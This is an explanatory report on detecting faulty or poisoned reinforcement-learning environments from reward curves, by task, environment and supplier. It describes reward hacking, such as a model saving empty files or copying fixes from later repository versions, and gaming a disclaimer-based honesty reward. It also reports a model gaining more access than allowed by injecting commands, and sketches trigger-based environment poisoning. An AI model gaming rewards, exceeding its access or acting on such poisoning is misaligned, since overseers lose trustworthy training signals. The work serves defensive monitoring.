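# Detecting anomalous reward curves by task, environment and supplier during reinforcement learning

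## Training on many environments and what a reward curve records

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large models do this across thousands of tasks from many suppliers. Some of these tasks have faulty scoring, usually by accident but conceivably by design. Anomaly detection on reward curves is an attempt to find the faulty tasks from scores already collected during training, by checking how high they are, how fast they rise and whether they jump.

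Defective training environments can affect a model's behaviour as well as waste computing time. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that such environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in its models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has also pointed to its environments as a source of recent trouble.

### Tasks, graders and rollouts

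An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software the model acts in, and a grader, which is the program or model that turns an attempt into a reward. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026. One of their examples is a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Another is a software repository frozen when some of its tests fail; the model has to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. The spreadsheet copy may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, so the amount of data in an environment varies widely.

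A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at one task. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that the grader marks as successful. A reward curve plots the average reward for a task, environment or supplier against training steps.

Some rewards are more complicated than a pass or fail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes a reward that sums equally weighted scores for the correct answer and the correct format. An early rise in such a curve may mean only that the model has learned to put its answer between the right tags. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, mixes four environments that each return a reward on their own scale. The average on its validation tasks rose from 0.508 at step 10 to 0.719 at step 40, but the paper notes that these figures are not accuracies. An average of 0.7 in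 one environment and 0.4 in another may differ only because the two graders score differently.

### How a score changes the model

DeepSeek trained its model with group relative policy optimisation, a method that compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. For each task the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each rollout receives an advantage:

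$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. One further term limits how far a single update can move the model, and another penalises drift from a reference copy.

Suppose $G$ is 16, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If four rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87 and the fifteen failures get −0.26 each. If all sixteen pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task at that step.

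In this formula, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The model's updates therefore depend on how rewards differ between rollouts of the same task, not on how high the average reward is.

Dividing by the standard deviation also raises the advantages on tasks where nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. When only one of sixteen rollouts passes, training strongly reinforces the method it used the first time that method appears, whether it is a trick or a real solution.

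*Outside the Purview of the Reward* uses a variant of the method that compares each rollout with the mean of the other fifteen, and its software filters out and replaces any group in which all rewards are equal. This saves computation but can distort the logged reward curve. Suppose the model never solves half the tasks in an environment and solves the other half 50% of the time. Its true pass rate is 25%, but a curve drawn only from the remaining groups would be close to 50%. That curve would also omit the tasks the model never solves, which may well have broken graders. Monitoring therefore requires the rewards from before filtering.

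Buyers choose tasks with this arithmetic in mind. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At a true pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 rollouts has a 72% chance of containing no successes, so the reward curve of a hard but good task can stay at zero for long stretches.

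### Who builds the environments

Four kinds of supplier appear in the Epoch AI interviews: startups that make only environments; data firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data; the laboratories' own teams; and, probably, software companies that help build environments around their own products. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack perhaps $300,000, and a single task usually $200 to $2,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, so a laboratory with a shared licence may be training on the same environments as its competitors.

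Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 environment startups, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen such companies, and that OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more. Environments and tasks also come from open sources. Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments, and DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for one model.

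Despite the number of startups, four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, according to an industry count cited in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026). Startups also change owners. Mercor bought Deeptune, one of the startups on Kourabi and Patel's list, in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Anyone who tracks quality by supplier should therefore record who built each environment as well as who sold it.

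Some environments are generated by software rather than written by people. *EnvSched* (2026), a paper on choosing training tasks, lists several collections of this kind, including one with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios and another with 1,000 environments. In the 191-environment collection, the generating program also produces the functions that grade the results. A mistake in that program could affect many graders at once, so for monitoring purposes the program is the supplier.

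### From one log to a table of curves

The raw material is a list with one row per rollout. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training data as a grid in which each combination of task and environment is a cell holding some number of rollouts. Add the training step and the supplier to each row, average the rewards over whichever rows share a label, and the same list yields curves at every level. Here is an invented example, with one supplier, three tasks and 16 rollouts of each task at each step shown:

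| Curve | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: build a pivot table | 25% | 31% | 38% | 44% |
| Task: file an expense report | 6% | 6% | 81% | 94% |
| Environment: office software (the two tasks above) | 16% | 19% | 59% | 69% |
| Environment: code repository (one task) | 50% | 56% | 56% | 63% |
| Supplier: all three tasks | 27% | 31% | 58% | 67% |

The expense-report task's curve rises by 75 percentage points between steps 200 and 300. Over the same steps, the environment's curve rises by about 41 points and the supplier's by 27. If the average covered 200 tasks instead of three, this jump would raise it by less than half a point, too little to notice.

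Tasks are hard to monitor separately mainly because each one produces too little data. At a true pass rate of 50%, the average of 16 rollouts has a standard error of 12.5 points. A task may also come up too rarely to have a curve. The training run in *DeepSeek-R1* went through its questions 1.6 times in 10,400 steps, so each question came up once or twice. Averaging over an environment gives a smoother curve but hides a single bad task.

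Four quantities are worth watching in such a table.

The level of a reward curve is the average reward over some stretch of steps. It depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the model's skill. If a laboratory retires each task once the model reaches 70% on it, the level drops every time a task is removed. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 environments whose problems get harder as the model improves, so the curve can stay flat while the model learns steadily.

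A jump is a change between neighbouring stretches of a reward curve that is too large for sampling noise to explain. In the invented table, the expense-report task moves by about 4.3 standard errors between steps 200 and 300, which is a jump. The pivot-table task moves by only 0.4 standard errors between steps 100 and 200, which is within sampling noise. Changes to the training settings can also cause jumps. The model's performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

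Learning speed is how fast the reward climbs, measured for instance by the number of steps the pass rate takes to rise from 20% to 60%. Comparing it across similar tasks can reveal one that climbs much faster than the rest, even if its curve shows no abrupt change at any single step.

The gradient contribution is the part of a model update that comes from one environment's rollouts. Unlike the other quantities, it is not a property of the reward curve, so the training software has to compute it separately. It bears more directly on harm, because an environment that contributes almost nothing to the updates can teach the model very little, even if its reward curve is odd.

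### Three causes of a strange curve

The expense-report task may be sound but unusual. The model may have failed until it found out how the form works. The formula would then have given its rare successes a large weight, and after that the model nearly always passed. People in the Epoch AI interviews expect something like this, and want some tasks with a 0% pass rate in the mix because they become learnable later.

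The model may also be exploiting an accidental defect in the environment. For example, the grader might check only that a file with the right name exists, and the model might have learned to save an empty one. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's author did not intend. In one real case, a model working on coding tasks looked up later versions of the repository, where the bug was already fixed.

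Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the general problem in terms of two functions. Write $r^\star(x,y)$ for what the developers actually want from output $y$ on task $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for what the grader pays. Their "proxy gap" is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

and reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs where $\tilde r$ is high and $r^\star$ is low. A reward curve plots $\tilde r$. The log has no column for $r^\star$, so a climb from honest learning and a climb from cheating can be the same line. Defects can also hold a curve down, as when a grader rejects every correct answer. A curve stuck at zero is ambiguous in its own way, and one startup founder told Barber and Denain that such a task may be infeasible unless a second person has solved it blind.

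The remaining possibility is deliberate poisoning, in which someone builds or alters an environment so that training on it teaches unwanted behaviour. The behaviour may appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. For example, the grader might pass expense reports that mention one particular company only if the model has also copied a password file. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies attacks of this kind on AI agents, carried out through a tampered environment, tampered data or a tampered base model. Its experiments use models that learn by imitating recorded actions. They make it plausible that a poisoned environment would also work in reinforcement learning, but they don't establish how it would affect a reward curve.

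The attacker may be someone other than the supplier. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, Mercor suffered a leak of 4 terabytes of data, and Meta suspended its work with the company. An intruder with enough access to a supplier's systems could presumably insert data as well as take it.

These causes call for different responses. A sound task should stay in training, because the model would lose a skill without it. A defective grader needs repair. A poisoned environment makes everything else from the same source suspect, as well as any model that has already trained on it. Any of these causes could produce the jump in the table, so somebody has to open the environment and read some rollouts to find out which one did.

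### Why anyone would use statistics for this

The usual ways of checking an environment are expensive. Laboratories can run ablations, training with and without a supplier's data and comparing the results. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese model makers now do this and blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be a mess. But each comparison takes extra training, which is hard to afford for thousands of environments one by one. Reading the rollouts is more direct, and there are a great many of them. With 512 rollouts per step for 10,400 steps, the run in *DeepSeek-R1* used about 5.3 million, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later on. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

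The rewards from the same run are 5.3 million short numbers, which a laptop can sort and average in seconds. They exist for every environment in training, including those nobody thought to inspect. No person or model has to read a transcript to use them, so most of the effort goes into keeping good labels.

A person still has to investigate each alarm that a statistical detector raises. Anthropic already had an automated review of all its environments, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than the system could vet them, because a human had to rule on each flag. Some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. A detector that adds hundreds of false alarms to reviewers' workload could easily leave a laboratory worse off than having no detector, so its usefulness depends heavily on how unusual the reward curves of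 sound tasks tend to look.

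## Observed training runs: how much the curves of sound tasks differ

The reward curves of sound tasks vary widely, even among tasks of the same kind that start at the same pass rate. Some climb steadily, some stay at zero for hundreds of steps and then rise sharply, and some decline. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who followed individual tasks to choose better training data, usually with small models and maths or coding tasks. The great majority of these tasks are probably sound, because a program can easily check their answers, though a few may be broken.

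### Six curve shapes in one pool of maths tasks

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 2,048 maths tasks for 20 epochs. An epoch is one pass through all the tasks, so each task has a curve of 20 points, and each point averages 16 rollouts. They summarised a curve by its gain (late average minus early average), its standard deviation, and the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a line and 0 if a line explains none of the variation. From these they defined six shapes:

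| Shape | Criterion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Gain above 0.4, with $R^2$ above 0.4 or standard deviation at most 0.35 | Steady rise |
| Sluggish | Gain of 0.15 to 0.4, or standard deviation above 0.35 | Gradual rise |
| Ineffective | Gain of −0.05 to 0.15, standard deviation at most 0.35 | Flat or noisy |
| Mastered | Early average above 0.9, gain below 0.1 | Near the ceiling |
| Unlearned | Late average below 0.1, gain below 0.1 | Near the floor |
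| Forgetting | Gain below −0.05 | Net decline |

The first three shapes, which the paper groups as learnable, cover about 41% of the pool. The other tasks stayed near the ceiling, stayed near the floor or got worse. A detector that treated steady improvement as normal would flag most of this pool as abnormal.

The criteria do not distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb. A curve that jumps from 0 to 100% halfway through the run has an $R^2$ of 0.75, so it counts as stable. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how common jumps are among sound tasks.

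Starting pass rates explain only part of the variation. Zhou and colleagues also sorted tasks into three groups by starting pass rate, then split each group into a half with larger gains and a half with smaller gains. Among maths tasks that started at about 17%, the pass rate rose by 29 percentage points in the larger-gain half and 6 in the other. Among those that started at about 0.15%, the gains were 11 points and 1 point. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because tasks with luckier samples also end up in the larger-gain half. Some of the difference still seems real, because training on the larger-gain half gave better benchmark accuracy in all six comparisons, three in maths and three in logic.

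Learning speed also varies widely. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on 1,023 maths tasks that earlier researchers had labelled easy, learnable or unlearnable. Average reward rose by 0.38 per 100 steps in the easy group, 0.11 in the learnable group and 0.04 in the group labelled unlearnable. The fastest rise was about nine times the slowest, and these are averages over many tasks, so single tasks must differ by more.

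It is also normal for a sound task's curve to fall. *RLoop* (2025) compares pairs of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and counts the problems that only the later one solves and those that only the earlier one solves. Early in training the gains outnumber the losses, but later the losses match and can exceed the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found similar turnover with a much more lenient test, which counts a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. Some problems that the original model never solved were solvable by epoch 2, but some of these were no longer solvable by epoch 20.

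### How well a task's shape repeats

If a task behaves the same way every time, its own past curve is the best guide to what is normal for it. Zhou and colleagues tested this by drawing two sets of 512 tasks that had 256 tasks in common, training a fresh copy of the model on each set, and comparing the shapes of the shared tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

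Here $p_o$ is the share of tasks that got the same label in both runs, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how common each label is. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.776 for the six shapes and 0.879 when tasks were labeled only as learnable or not learnable. For Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family, the values were 0.762 and 0.872.

That is good agreement for such noisy curves, and most of the mismatches were between neighbouring shapes, such as stable and sluggish. But the labels are so broad that a task can be labelled stable in both runs even if its reward rises at epoch 4 in one and epoch 12 in the other. Kappa is therefore little evidence of whether a jump repeats at the same epoch. Both runs also used the same starting model, algorithm and settings, which a laboratory changes from one model to the next.

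Chance alone can change which tasks a model solves and when. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of 1,024 maths tasks. They then restarted training twice from the step when the most tasks were turning from unsolved to solved. The two continuations had the same starting weights, data order and settings, and differed only in the random sampling of rollouts. Of the 134 problems still unsolved on a hard benchmark, one continuation went on to solve an average of 12 and the other 8.3.

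The first continuation solved about 120 training tasks that had previously been unsolved, and failed to solve about 116 that had previously been solved. A task counted as solved if any of 64 rollouts succeeded, so many of these tasks probably had a pass rate of 1 or 2% and happened to succeed in one evaluation but not the other. A monitor that raised an alarm each time a task first succeeded would pick up all of this turnover.

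### Plateaus followed by sudden success

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest plateaus and jumps. It uses coding puzzles from an old browser game, Manufactoria, rewritten in a new programming language so that no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of 742 training puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter starting model failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle. Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement because there were no successes to learn from. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed. That reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

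From that point, they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden success after a long period without visible progress. In a second experiment, the same starting model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The average pass rate over 6,000 tasks stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to roughly 70%.

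Both curves would trigger almost any detector, but in both cases the model had learned to solve the problem. It also solved test puzzles outside the training set, so it is very unlikely to have just memorised answers. The jumps appeared in the averages of whole task families because one discovery let the model solve hundreds of tasks at once. A jump across an entire environment is therefore no stronger evidence of a broken grader than a jump on a single task.

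Some plateaus never end. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the same recipe with partial credit never produced a full success. The pass-or-fail curves would not have distinguished the two families during the first few hundred steps.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why learning is sometimes smooth and sometimes sudden. It analyses a simplified one-layer language model that learns to chain simple operations and is rewarded only for the final answer. An untrained model can't solve long chains. If the training mix contains chains of many lengths, each only slightly longer than the last, learning one length makes the next learnable and progress is steady. If the next length is many times longer, the reward stalls for a long time before it jumps. The paper's multiplication runs matched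 the theory. With a full range of number lengths, the model progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. With only a few widely spaced lengths, performance on the longer numbers stayed at zero for long stretches, then jumped late or not at all.

This makes a task's curve depend on the other tasks in the mix. If a laboratory drops one supplier's medium-difficulty tasks, progress on another supplier's hard tasks may stall, and adding medium-difficulty tasks may cause rewards to jump in another environment. The content of the other tasks matters as well as their difficulty. Sun and colleagues found that training on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of their target family of tasks, while equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not help. A monitoring system should log changes to the task mix alongside the rewards, because those changes can explain jumps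 in environments that nobody modified.

Signs of an approaching jump may appear outside the reward log. Zhu and colleagues compared failed rollouts on tasks that the model would soon solve with those on tasks that stayed unsolved. The model was more uncertain about its early words on the tasks it would soon solve, as if it were still trying different openings. All these rollouts had the same reward, so their reward curves were identical. It would be useful to know whether the model shows the same uncertainty before it discovers a cheat.

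### Why averages look smoother than tasks

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Seed research team at ByteDance, has 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific modelling and theorem proving. Five AI agents worked on each task for 12 hours, three times over. The curves for single tasks include smooth gains, long plateaus, abrupt breakthroughs and irregular declines. Averaged over all 134 tasks, however, they closely follow

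$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest attainable score, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. The mean $R^2$ is 0.998, and the error of the fit shrinks steadily as more tasks enter the average.

The effect of averaging carries over to reinforcement learning, because many jumps at scattered times add up to a smooth curve whatever produced them. But there's no reason to expect the same formula or values in a training run. The agents in EdgeBench improve by trying things and reading feedback, while their weights stay fixed. The curves also plot an average of best-so-far scores against hours of work on one task.

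Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes this arithmetic in its simplest form. A learner meets situation $k$ with probability $p_k$ and masters it completely the first time. After $t$ trials, the chance that it has already mastered the next situation is

$$L(t) = 1 - \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)^t$$

Each component of this sum jumps instantly from ignorance to mastery, but the total rises smoothly. The total approaches its limit exponentially if all situations are equally common, and as a power law if their frequencies follow a power law, in which case rare situations delay it for a very long time. Novikov also shows that three different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, and concludes that one cannot infer from the shape how the learner works. This is a reason not to fit a standard curve to an environment and treat a good fit as evidence of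 honest learning.

Averaging smooths the curve only if the jumps come at different times. In the bouncing-ball experiment they came at the same time, and an average over 6,000 tasks was still abrupt.

### A toy model of learning time

A small calculation shows why some sound tasks take much longer than others, and why a curve can look like a jump when nothing sudden has happened. Suppose the model has one adjustable number for a task, its logit $z$, and the pass rate is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then $dp/dz = p(1-p)$.

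Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what common training methods maximise when the reward is pass or fail. The plain method, policy gradient on the mean reward, maximises $p$ itself. With learning rate $\eta$, the logit and the pass rate change as

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

A low pass rate slows learning twice, because successes are rare and because a given change in $z$ barely moves $p$ when $p$ is close to zero. Integrating from the starting pass rate $p_0$ to 50% gives the learning time $T$:

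$$\eta T = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \frac{1}{p_0}$$

Group relative policy optimisation, with its division by the standard deviation, maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead when groups are large, as Davis and Recht show. The logit then moves at the rate $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the same integration gives

$$\eta T = \frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}} \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{p_0}}$$

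In units of $1/\eta$, the times to reach 50% are:

| Starting pass rate | Mean-reward method | Group normalisation, large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 |

The two methods may use different learning rates, so the figures are comparable only within a column. Learning from a 0.1% start takes 76 times as long as from a 10% start with the mean-reward method, and 12 times as long with group normalisation.

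The same equations produce plateaus. With the mean-reward method, a task that starts at a 0.1% pass rate spends almost 99% of its learning time below 10% and rises from 10% to 50% in the last 1%. With group normalisation, it spends 92% of the time below 10%. On a plot of the whole run, either curve looks like a jump, though the logit rises throughout.

How long the slowest tasks take depends on how many start with a pass rate near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied the single-attempt success rates of language models on 128 maths problems, and of attempts to break the safety training of several leading models with 159 harmful requests. In most cases the success rates had a power-law tail near zero, meaning that the density of tasks at success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for some positive $b$. The share of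 tasks with a starting pass rate below $x$ is then proportional to $x^b$ when $x$ is small.

Putting this into the approximate learning times gives

$$P(T > t) \propto t^{-b} \ \text{(mean reward)}, \qquad P(T > t) \propto t^{-2b} \ \text{(group normalisation)}$$

These tails are heavy enough that the variance is infinite if the exponent is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if it is 1 or less. If starting pass rates are spread evenly near zero, then $b = 1$, and the mean-reward method gives an infinite mean while group normalisation gives an infinite variance. A real run has finitely many tasks, so its standard deviation is finite, but it depends mostly on the few slowest tasks.

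The tail may be shorter in practice, for several reasons. One model in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B, complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts and had no such tail. The maths results come from Pythia, a family of older, fairly weak models. Buyers also tend to reject tasks that the model almost never solves. The toy model treats each task separately, whereas in real training a model can get better at a hard task by practising easier ones.

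### What small groups do to hard tasks

The square-root law assumes that a group is large enough to contain some successes. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance that 16 rollouts include at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%. On average, the task has to come up 63 times before the model can learn anything from it.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a general bound for this one-logit model. With groups of $G$ rollouts, the expected number of visits before the task reaches any higher target is at least

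$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p_0)^G-p_0^G} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{G\,p_0}$$

because the pass rate cannot move until a group contains both a success and a failure. Learning time therefore grows as $1/p_0$ again once the pass rate is far below $1/G$, which is about 6% for groups of 16.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand et al., 2026) gives a formula for the average update at any group size. For a pass rate of 0.1% and 16 rollouts, the average update is about an eighth of what the large-group theory predicts. Group normalisation thus shortens the wait for moderately hard tasks, but the far tail still falls off only as $t^{-b}$.

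A reward curve that stays at zero is weak evidence that a grader is broken, because the model may be able to solve the task, but only rarely. A task with a true pass rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of recording no success in a run of 20 epochs, assuming its pass rate doesn't improve. If the task comes up only twice, as a question might in DeepSeek-R1's training, that chance rises to 97%. Real logs contain many solvable tasks with no recorded success. Chakma and colleagues took 218 tasks that had gone without reward in at least one of five training runs and gave the model 128 new rollouts on each. It solved 116 of them at least once.

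Filtering tasks by pass rate before training doesn't remove every task that the model almost never solves. Some buyers require at least one success in 128 rollouts, and a task with a true pass rate of 0.1% has a 12% chance of meeting that standard. A large enough purchase will therefore include some of these tasks.

### Alarm thresholds for heavy-tailed curves

Flagging anything more than three standard deviations from the mean is a common way to find outliers, but it works badly for learning times. For normally distributed data, it flags about 0.3% of sound cases.

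In an invented set of 1,000 sound tasks, learning times are spaced evenly through a distribution with a tail exponent of 1, a minimum of 10 steps and a median of 20. The slowest task takes 20,000 steps. The mean is 89 steps and the standard deviation is 697, so the upper threshold, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 2,180 steps. Five sound tasks exceed it. Leaving out the slowest task cuts the standard deviation to 298, which shows how little the standard deviation reflects a typical task.

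The lower threshold is worse. The slow sound tasks pull it down to about 2,000 steps below zero, so the rule can never flag a task for being learned too fast. Unusually fast learning is what one would expect from an easy cheat.

Taking logarithms of the learning times helps. In the same example, the thresholds become about 1.4 and 546 steps. A task can now fall below the lower threshold, though a cheat that takes two steps to learn would still go undetected. The upper threshold now flags 18 sound tasks, when a normal distribution would lead us to expect one or two. Logarithms shorten the tail but don't make the distribution normal, so the usual false-alarm rates still don't apply.

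Ranks and quantiles require no assumptions about the shape of the distribution of learning times. A laboratory could inspect the fastest 1% of comparable tasks, here 10 tasks, however slow the slowest ones are. A task learned in two steps would be first on the list. Quantiles also work when the model never learns some tasks. Those tasks have no learning time to include in a mean, but they still count as slower than every task that reached the target, so the median is well defined as long as more than half the tasks reach it. The drawback is that a fixed quantile always flags some tasks, even when every task is sound.

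The sampling noise in a raw pass rate depends on its level. For 16 rollouts, the standard error drops from 12.5 points at a pass rate of 50% to 3.5 points at 2%. Okonkwo and colleagues point out that converting the pass rate $p$ to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ makes the noise nearly constant, with a variance of about $1/(4n)$ for $n$ rollouts, except very close to 0 or 100%. One threshold can then serve tasks at most levels. The conversion corrects only for sampling noise, not for the additional spread between sound tasks, called overdispersion.

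Comparing tasks that started at the same pass rate removes some of that spread, because the starting rate strongly affects learning time. But the starting rate is hard to measure. Chakma and colleagues repeatedly picked out the tasks with a pass rate of at most 10%, and measured agreement between two such sets as the number of tasks in both divided by the number in either. With 8 to 16 rollouts per task, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per task. Most of the disagreement comes from sampling, since evaluating one model twice at 32 rollouts per task reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between separately trained models. Even 242 rollouts are too few for the hardest tasks. A task with a 0.1% pass rate would most likely show no successes and look the same as one at 0.01%, which would take about ten times as long to learn under the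 toy model.

A laboratory can also predict a task's curve from a trial run. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on 512 tasks and used it to estimate the late pass rates of all 2,048. The ranking of the estimates had a correlation of 0.876 with the ranking in the full run. A task that does far better than its forecast would be worth checking, and unlike a comparison with other tasks, this method accounts for the task's own difficulty. However, a grader that was already broken during the trial run may produce the same suspicious curve in both runs, so the task would match its forecast and go undetected.

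## What laboratories have reported from their own training runs

Anthropic and Google both described problems in their own reinforcement learning during 2026. The clues they mention are odd text from the model, flags from automated review and errors in the software that computes rewards. Neither company credits a reward curve with exposing any of these problems, though either may use such curves without saying so.

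### A rollback prompted by odd comments

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of customers that April. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, including on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It also kept piling on disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments to stop it learning them again.

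A reward curve could easily have been misleading here, because the honesty reward would have risen with every disclaimer that earned points. The notes to the reviewer pose a different problem. The model picked up this habit in some environments and carried it into others, where it may not have affected the score. Reward curves could therefore have been normal in the environments where the habit looked most out of place.

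Anthropic had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's tendency to hack rewards only late in training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two layers of checks for Mythos Preview. Before training, the company looked for possible hacks and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward. During training, it monitored individual rollouts. The checks before training found many faults, but Anthropic had not measured how effective they were and knew they had missed some bad environments.

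*Section 4b*, from a set of online notes on the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), describes another tool, which monitored the model's internal activity. The tool periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which internal features linked to concepts such as reward hacking or deception were unusually active, at the 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A fixed quantile threshold always flags some transcripts, so the results depend heavily on the final filter.

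In the same notes, *Section 4a* reports that monitors flagged the model in about 0.2% of training episodes for gaining more access than the task allowed, for instance by injecting commands. If every one of these episodes turned a failure into a pass, the average pass rate over the whole run would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. If they also all came from environments that supplied 1% of the run's episodes, the pass rate in those environments would rise by 20 points. The single figure for the whole run doesn't show how concentrated the flagged episodes were.

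### The April freeze

Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month in April, when new environments were arriving faster than its reviewers could check them. It rebuilt the underlying software and its review process, and introduced a specification that all rewards and environments must meet. The staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it during the freeze, and every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

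During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. All of these can arise by accident, so the figure is not evidence of deliberate poisoning.

The share of environments flagged is also different from the share that were faulty. If a review flags a fraction $s$ of faulty environments and a fraction $f$ of sound ones, and the true share of faulty environments is $q$, then the flagged share is $sq + f(1-q)$. Setting this to 10% and solving for $q$ gives

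$$q = \frac{0.10 - f}{s - f}$$

With $f$ at 1%, the true share of faulty environments is about 10% if the review catches 90% of them ($s$ = 90%), and 18% if it catches 50%. With $f$ at 5% and $s$ at 90%, the true share is about 6%. Anthropic reinstated flagged environments only after fixing them, which suggests that most of the flags were correct and $f$ was small. It has not published an estimate of $s$, the number of environments it had, or the share of rollouts that came from the flagged ones.

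Comparing a detector's flags with human reviewers' verdicts can underestimate its accuracy, as the dismissed flags at Anthropic show. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a correct flag, it counts as a false alarm and the detector looks less accurate than it is. A laboratory that then raised the alarm threshold would miss more faulty environments. In response, Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

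Faults may be much more common in some collections. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released from its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs. A Git log is the history of changes to a piece of software, and a model can copy a bug's later fix from it. CMLKevin and Sun give the figure in one sentence without explaining how it was counted, and they are promoting their own auditing project. A leak also gives a model only an opportunity to cheat, which it may not take.

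Even so, a figure anywhere near two thirds would be a serious problem for outlier detection. The typical reward curve in such a collection could come from a model copying answers, and the curves from the sound third would then look anomalous because they rise more slowly.

### What training on 80 hackable environments did

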